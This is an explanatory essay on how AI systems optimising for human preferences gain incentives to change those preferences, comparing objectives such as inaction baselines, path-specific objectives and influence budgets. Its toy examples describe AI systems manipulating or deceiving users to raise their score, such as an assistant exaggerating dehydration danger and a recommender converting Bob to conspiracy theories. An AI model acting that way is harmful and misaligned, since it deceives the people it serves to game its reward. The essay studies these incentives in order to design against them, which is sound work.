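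Charlie's example also still holds in part. He is one unit short of his aim before and after the change, so if his disappointment depends only on the shortfall, 4 of the 5 points he loses are due to anxiety. Without those 4 points of loss, he ends up no worse off than he began. But his assistant still gains by raising his aim, and the easiest way to do that may be to exaggerate the danger of dehydration. His false belief doesn't directly raise the assistant's score, but it makes him drink more, which does. So an intent target can reward deception when a person's beliefs affect what they do.

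Practical systems may also be unable to keep beliefs and moods out of θ. To infer someone's wants from biased feedback, a system needs to know the biases, and Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that behaviour alone can't in general reveal both. They add that separating beliefs from wants also requires value judgements, such as which beliefs to correct before scoring. A system that its designers describe as serving people's wants is therefore likely to serve a mixture of wants, beliefs and moods, and it can have the incentives of an approval target to the extent that it serves beliefs and moods.

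### What toy examples can prove

Bob's scores don't come from measurements of a real person. If converted Bob scored each showing at 10 instead of 100, influence would total 10H − 110, which is always less than the 10H for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that people in those states could plausibly give their numbers, but they chose the numbers to make the examples work.

Under the real-time target, if ordinary Bob objects more strongly to being converted, converted Bob can outweigh the objection by raising his own scores. In a ten-step run, doing nothing earns 100 points, and the nine showings after the first earn 900. Ordinary Bob can therefore block his conversion by scoring the first showing at −801, which brings the total for influence down to 99. If converted Bob then raises his score for each later showing from 100 to 101, the total becomes −801 + 909 = 108, and influence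 wins again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest never ends, so the scores can't settle which Bob should prevail.

Carroll and colleagues' general defense of such simple examples is that they serve as existence proofs. Each one shows that a particular target can fail, and simplicity makes that easier to show. A single counterexample refutes the claim that scoring by initial wants, or using a one-step horizon, removes every incentive to influence people. The examples also give the system full knowledge of the person's wants and how they change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing a target is still difficult when nothing is uncertain. They are right about choosing a target, but a real system that predicts people badly may also fail to find the influence that would raise its score, as the robot arm that assumed a fixed goal did.

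Existence proofs can't show how often targets fail in practice, but the paper also compares the targets to current training methods. It compares recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to the real-time target, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. It compares a reward model that is trained once and then optimised to the initial target, and standard RLHF to the final target, because raters judge a reply after reading it. These comparisons assume that the system can tell what state a person is in, that everyone changes by the same rules and that training covers enough situations. They also depend on what counts as a step, since RLHF resembles the final target if each word is a step but a myopic target if each reply is. Carroll and colleagues concede that treating every word as a chance to change the rater stretches the idea of preference change. If these assumptions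 fail, they expect training to produce an arbitrary mixture of different people's states, which would have its own influence incentives. Experiments like those on chatbots and recommenders are needed to test whether deployed systems act on such incentives.

Some economists and engineers would avoid the choice between targets by treating θ as one more fact about the world and using a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that the most natural version is the real-time target, under which the system converts Bob. In other versions, the designer still has to specify which state is used to score which step. She can always rewrite a target as an ordinary problem with a single reward function, but only after she has chosen the target, so the rewriting doesn't help her choose.

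The fitness trainer example shows why the choice can't come from the mathematics alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but once a nudge has energised her, she scores further nudges at 100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but want Bob's system to leave him alone. But the two examples have the same states, actions and scores, so a target based only on these must treat Diana and Bob alike.

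One could object that the model leaves out what distinguishes Diana's case from Bob's, such as whether the change rests on false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on missing information, but doubt that a system could learn everything relevant from people's feedback. They also point out that the case for nudging Diana is disputable, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace. A designer who wants to treat Diana and Bob differently has to decide which of their selves has authority, or which ways of changing a person are acceptable.

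## Rules that limit how far a system may change a person's wants

A designer who can't decide whether ordinary Bob or converted Bob should have authority can try to limit the system's influence instead. The simplest limits use the inaction baseline, which is how the person would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues compare three such rules. Under all three, the system leaves ordinary Bob unchanged, but the rules differ in what else they block.

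### Three rules built on inaction

The natural-shifts objective scores every step by the wants the person would have had at that step without the system:

maximise E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})].

The probability is the chance that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t if left alone. The penalty on the simulated recommender used the same idea, but with a random recommender instead of inaction.

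This objective removes the lock-in that an initial target causes when someone has converted Bob before the system arrives. Under natural shifts, the system shows him conspiracy theories once, because even without the system he would still have been a convert at that step. It then stops, because he would have recovered by the next step without it.

But the objective ignores how the person feels about what the system has done to him. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system makes him a poet and ignores his misery. The system keeps giving the reader clickbait even after it has disillusioned her, because she would have gone on trusting her news feed if left alone. A tutor also gets no credit for a pupil's new love of algebra if the pupil would never have acquired it alone.

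The constrained objective forbids any departure from the baseline. It maximises the real-time score, but only among policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

This rule protects Derek and the reader, but it also forbids the work of every tutor or therapist who succeeds in changing what someone wants. Taken literally, it would forbid almost any contact with a person.

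The constraint also applies to the result rather than the means. Suppose Alice's assistant can help her cook, and the cooking would give her a taste for salad that she wouldn't otherwise acquire. The assistant can obey the rule either by not helping or by helping and also putting her off salad. Although the rule is meant to prevent influence, it gives the assistant a reason to manipulate her if helping scores well.

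Carroll and colleagues' third rule allows influence when every version of the person accepts the result. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π by the wants of cognitive state θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where a reachable state is one that some policy could bring about. Inaction always passes this test, so they add a second condition. The chosen policy must be Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest.

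The table gives the best policy under each rule when Bob starts as his ordinary self, Diana starts tired and the reader starts out trusting. For the reader, inaction means showing news.

| Rule | Bob | Derek | The reader | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Do nothing | Encourage poetry | Clickbait | Do nothing | Make him aim for three units |
| No departure from the baseline | Do nothing | Do nothing | News | Do nothing | Do nothing |
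| Every version agrees | Do nothing | Do nothing | News | Do nothing | Make him aim for three units |

The constrained objective leaves only inaction in these five cases. Unambiguous desirability leaves only inaction whenever every other policy would make some version of the person worse off by that version's own wants. Converted Bob would welcome more conspiracy theories, but ordinary Bob would rather be left alone, and his objection is enough to rule them out.

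The versions of a person that get a veto include some that may never exist. If an assistant could turn Alice into someone who hates cooking, that version of her can veto cooking lessons, even if the assistant would never make that change. The more ways a system has to change a person, the less this rule may let it do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems right for a system whose only use is to show Bob conspiracy theories, but harsh for one that works as a fitness trainer.

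Charlie's case shows a different problem. Carroll and colleagues say their rule guarantees no harm to any self, but it holds each self's wants fixed while comparing outcomes. The original Charlie would rather drink two units of water than one. Anxious Charlie wants three, so he also prefers two to one. Because all his versions agree, the rule lets the assistant frighten him about dehydration. No version of Charlie compares being anxious with not being anxious, so the rule ignores the anxiety's effect on him.

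### Ignoring what an action gains through a person's wants

Path-specific objectives allow a system to affect a person's wants but give it no credit for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues designed them for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as users' preferences, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The designer removes the system's reason to control those preferences, and so doesn't have to specify which ones are desirable.

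Let a be an action and Z the person's wants. The calculation has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a default action, ā, such as doing nothing.
2. The designer estimates Z(ā), the way her wants would develop after the default.
3. For each available action, the system works out the reward it would get if her wants developed as Z(ā), whatever the action would really do to them.
4. The system takes the action with the highest result.

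An ordinary agent maximises U(a, Z(a)), while this one maximises U(a, Z(ā)).

```
Ordinary objective
   action --> her wants ---------> reward
   action --> rest of the world -> reward

Path-specific objective
   action --> rest of the world -------------------> reward
   default action --> wants she would have had ----> reward
   action --> her actual wants
```

As with the repaired recommender, no path in the lower diagram leads through her actual wants to the reward, so the system has no incentive to try to change them. It may still change them as a side effect, because the objective changes only how the reward is calculated.

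Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to take the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will keep blocking the short way, so it expects no reward there and goes the long way round. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it did not seek.

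A path-specific objective also removes an incentive that natural shifts leaves in place. The simulated robot arm gained by changing its user's goal because her later commands then helped it finish the task. Natural shifts replaces her wants only when scoring outcomes, so the arm could still raise its score by changing what she does. A path-specific objective replaces them everywhere, including when predicting what she will do. If the designer treats her goal as delicate, the arm plans as if she will give the commands she would have given without its influence, so it gains nothing by changing her goal.

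Farquhar and colleagues used the toy news service of Krueger and colleagues to test how much influence remains as a side effect. In that service, an outer loop used a score to choose which recommenders to copy. They changed the score so that it was calculated as if readers' interests had developed without the recommender's influence. Readers' interests then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

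The drift continued because an accurate recommender shows readers the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation exposure always increases interest. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

The designer also has to estimate wants that never occurred. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the person under a trusted default policy, using a rule for how her wants usually develop, or, most crudely, assuming that her wants stay as they are. They warn that beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish the effect of an action along chosen causal paths, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

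In the general version, each estimate starts from the person's current state. This lets the system adapt when Alice changes for reasons of her own, but it also makes any change the system has already caused part of the new starting point. A series of small side effects could therefore change what she wants a great deal, even if no single decision was meant to do so.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the amount of influence directly, whether or not the system has any reason to seek it. Their bounded-influence rule compares a policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each time t, the divergence is

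Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

which is the distance between the average preferences the two policies would produce. The system may use π only if

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B.

The per-step bound δ_max is meant to limit sudden shifts, and the budget B limits the total change. The distance measure d depends on how the designer represents preferences. If preferences are represented as a list of numbers, d can be ordinary geometric distance. If nobody can observe them, the designer can compare what people would choose in the same situation under each policy.

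Suppose Alice's taste for fast food is measured from 0 to 1 and would stay at 0.2 without her assistant. If the assistant raises it to 0.3 for 50 steps, the divergence is 0.1 at each step and the total is 5. If it raises her taste to 0.7 for a single step, the total is 0.5. The budget therefore penalises lasting changes more than brief ones, which suits a case like Alice's but also heavily penalises a teacher for lasting changes in a student.

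Kanwal and Tran say the per-step bound limits the speed of change, but their formula measures how far Alice is from the baseline at each step. With δ_max at 0.1, her assistant could move her taste from 0.2 to 0.3 in one step or over a year. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much the divergence can grow from one step to the next.

Comparing averages also misses some influence. Suppose a news feed is equally likely to push a moderate reader to either political extreme. On a scale where the extremes are 0 and 1, she would have stayed at 0.5 without the feed. Her expected position with it is also 0.5, so the divergence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares whole distributions.

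For Bob, the result depends on the numbers the designer picks. Let the distance between his two states be 1. If δ_max is below 1, the system can never convert him. If δ_max is 1 and B is 3, a system with a real-time target can raise its score by converting him for the last three steps of the run.

The baseline for measuring change matters as much as the limits. Kanwal and Tran say that minimal intervention may be the right comparison in some settings, but that an educational system might be better compared with a human tutor. A pupil who comes to love algebra would use up much of the budget if the baseline were minimal intervention, but perhaps none of it if the baseline were a tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course involves harm such as addiction. A limit on departures from that course would also limit how far a system could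 help the person overcome the addiction.

### An assistant that holds on to old values

A baseline taken from the past can also stop people adapting when their circumstances change. In July 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published a simulation of this problem, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. It contains 1,000 people, each with an assistant that keeps a record of its user's values. Leaving out the influence of neighbours and random variation, a person's values change by the rule

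V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M − V) + w(E − V).

Here V stands for her present values, M for the assistant's record of them and E for the values that best suit current conditions. The number w measures how quickly she learns from experience. At each step M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, so it reflects her past values. The parameter α measures how strongly the assistant pulls her back towards M. The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they note that the term usually means something else.

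In one test, the researchers suddenly moved E and measured how long people took to regain 90 per cent of their earlier utility. Recovery took longer when α was higher. After a more extreme shock in another test, people with α at 0.1 dropped severely but recovered quickly, while people with α at 0.5 remained badly adapted.

The equations also give the lag when conditions change at a steady speed v. For one person and her assistant, the lag settles at

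v × (α + λ) / (λw).

With the simulation's defaults of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 20v when α is 0, 40v when α is 0.1 and 120v when α is 0.5. The distance between the person and her assistant's record is v/λ, or 10v, for every α. She can therefore fall far behind her circumstances while the assistant matches her as well as ever. People in the simulation decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches them, so they keep relying on it.

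The researchers built the pull towards past values into the simulation, so it doesn't show that real assistants exert one. The simulation also defines utility by closeness to E, which makes adapting good by definition, though the researchers acknowledge that resisting changes in society can be morally necessary.

The result still matters for the choice of baseline. If an assistant keeps a person close to her initial values, she seems hardly influenced when measured against those values, even though she differs greatly from how she would have developed without the assistant. An influence budget based on initial wants would therefore permit the assistant that keeps her there most strongly, while one based on inaction, meaning what she would have wanted without the assistant, would count its effect as influence.

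The researchers also tried an adaptive assistant, which pulls less strongly when a person's values are far from E. In the simulation, this let people move away from their old values. It worked better when the assistant also updated its record faster, because otherwise the old record pulled people back later. But this method requires knowing E. In a simulation E is a list of numbers, but for Alice someone would have to decide which values suit her circumstances.

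### Teaching, therapy and sour grapes

Teaching and therapy are supposed to change what people want, so a rule based only on the size of a change can't distinguish a good therapist from a cult. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

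The alignment researcher Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. On her account, roughly, legitimacy depends on how a change came about and whether the person could still direct it and change course. A pupil learning algebra can question her tutor, compare algebra with other subjects and give it up, while a person whose feed hides every opposing view has much less chance to correct how it is changing her. A large change can therefore be legitimate and a small one illegitimate. A system following this account would have to track what a person could have found out, refused or reversed, which the scores she gives to outcomes do not show.

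The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) raises a difficulty for the inaction baseline. It discusses adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what is available without the person choosing or noticing the change. The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasts this process with deliberately training oneself to want something different.

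The robot in the cooking game would produce an adaptive preference if it blocked the player's way to the plates until she came to like onions. Such preferences also form without AI. Someone who has never had a realistic chance of going to university may sincerely say she doesn't want to go. All three inaction rules give weight to that want, and the constrained objective forbids an adviser from changing it. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes people's preferences about work, care and risk in similar ways.

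A system shouldn't necessarily override every adapted want. Donald Bruckner published a defence of adaptive preferences in 2009, and some of them seem sensible. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to what she can do, and few people would want an assistant to revive her longing to run. Telling her apart from the woman who dismisses university requires knowing what each could still do and how her want formed.

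### Letting people decide which wants to have

A designer might leave these judgements to the person. People have wants about their own wants, which philosophers call higher-order preferences. For example, a patient who craves alcohol may ask a therapist to help him stop wanting it. Under this proposal, the system may change a want if the person wants it changed.

Carroll and colleagues' model could express this if its scores also depended on changes in the person. For example, the score could be R_θ(s, a, s′, θ′), where θ′ is the person's cognitive state after the action. Ordinary Bob could then give a low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and Charlie could object to becoming anxious even if he drank more water.

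Kanwal and Tran borrow the term "meta-preferences" from Franklin and colleagues (2022) but use it for five constraints on the system, one of which is bounded influence. Their proposal leaves less to the individual because it sets these general constraints before anyone asks her what kind of person she wants to be.

The proposal works well when a person wants the change beforehand and is still glad of it later. The case of Diana, the tired woman on the sofa, is harder. While she is tired, she rejects her trainer's nudges and, we can suppose, doesn't want to become someone who welcomes them. Once a nudge has energised her, both what she wants and what she wants to want have changed.

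The trainer leaves her on the sofa if it follows what she wanted beforehand, and nudges her if it follows what she wants afterwards. A rule that accepts later approval allows the nudge, but it also allows Bob's conversion, because converted Bob approves of it. Kanwal and Tran's constraint of "reflective endorsement" has this weakness. It uses the person's preferences at the end to judge the whole course of events, so by itself it would reward a system for producing someone who approves.

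A cooling-off period doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Diana and Bob both approve of the changes if asked straight away. If the system does nothing for a step, Diana becomes tired again and rejects the nudges, and Bob becomes his ordinary self and rejects the conspiracy theories, so a rule that asks after a break blocks both changes.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose the trainer gives tired Diana a weight of w and energised Diana a weight of 1 − w. With the scores in the example, a nudge beats doing nothing if

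−100w + 100(1 − w) > 10w − 100(1 − w),

which holds when w is below about 0.65. Equal weights would therefore favour the nudge, but they would also favour converting Bob, whose scores are the same.

One could instead ask Diana on a day when she is neither exhausted nor exhilarated. She might give the trainer permission to nudge her when she is tired, much as Alice asked her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. This works for changes a person can foresee, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't appreciate beforehand. Someone who has never cared for music can't say in advance whether she wants to become devoted to it. If a teacher ignored her reluctance and taught her to love music, her gratitude would be real, but she would not have given permission beforehand.

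Information about how each person's wants changed can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Under Kanwal and Tran's "epistemic integrity" constraint, a system must not be expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The constraint blocks Bob's conversion if it depends on believing falsehoods, but Diana can learn to welcome nudges without believing anything false. The constraint would also stop Charlie's assistant from exaggerating the danger of dehydration.

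Kanwal and Tran apply this constraint only to factual errors and advise caution where the evidence is weak. It therefore wouldn't protect Alice from an assistant that told her only reassuring truths about her diet until she knowingly cared less about her health. She would be glad of the change, and the main evidence against it would be her original request.
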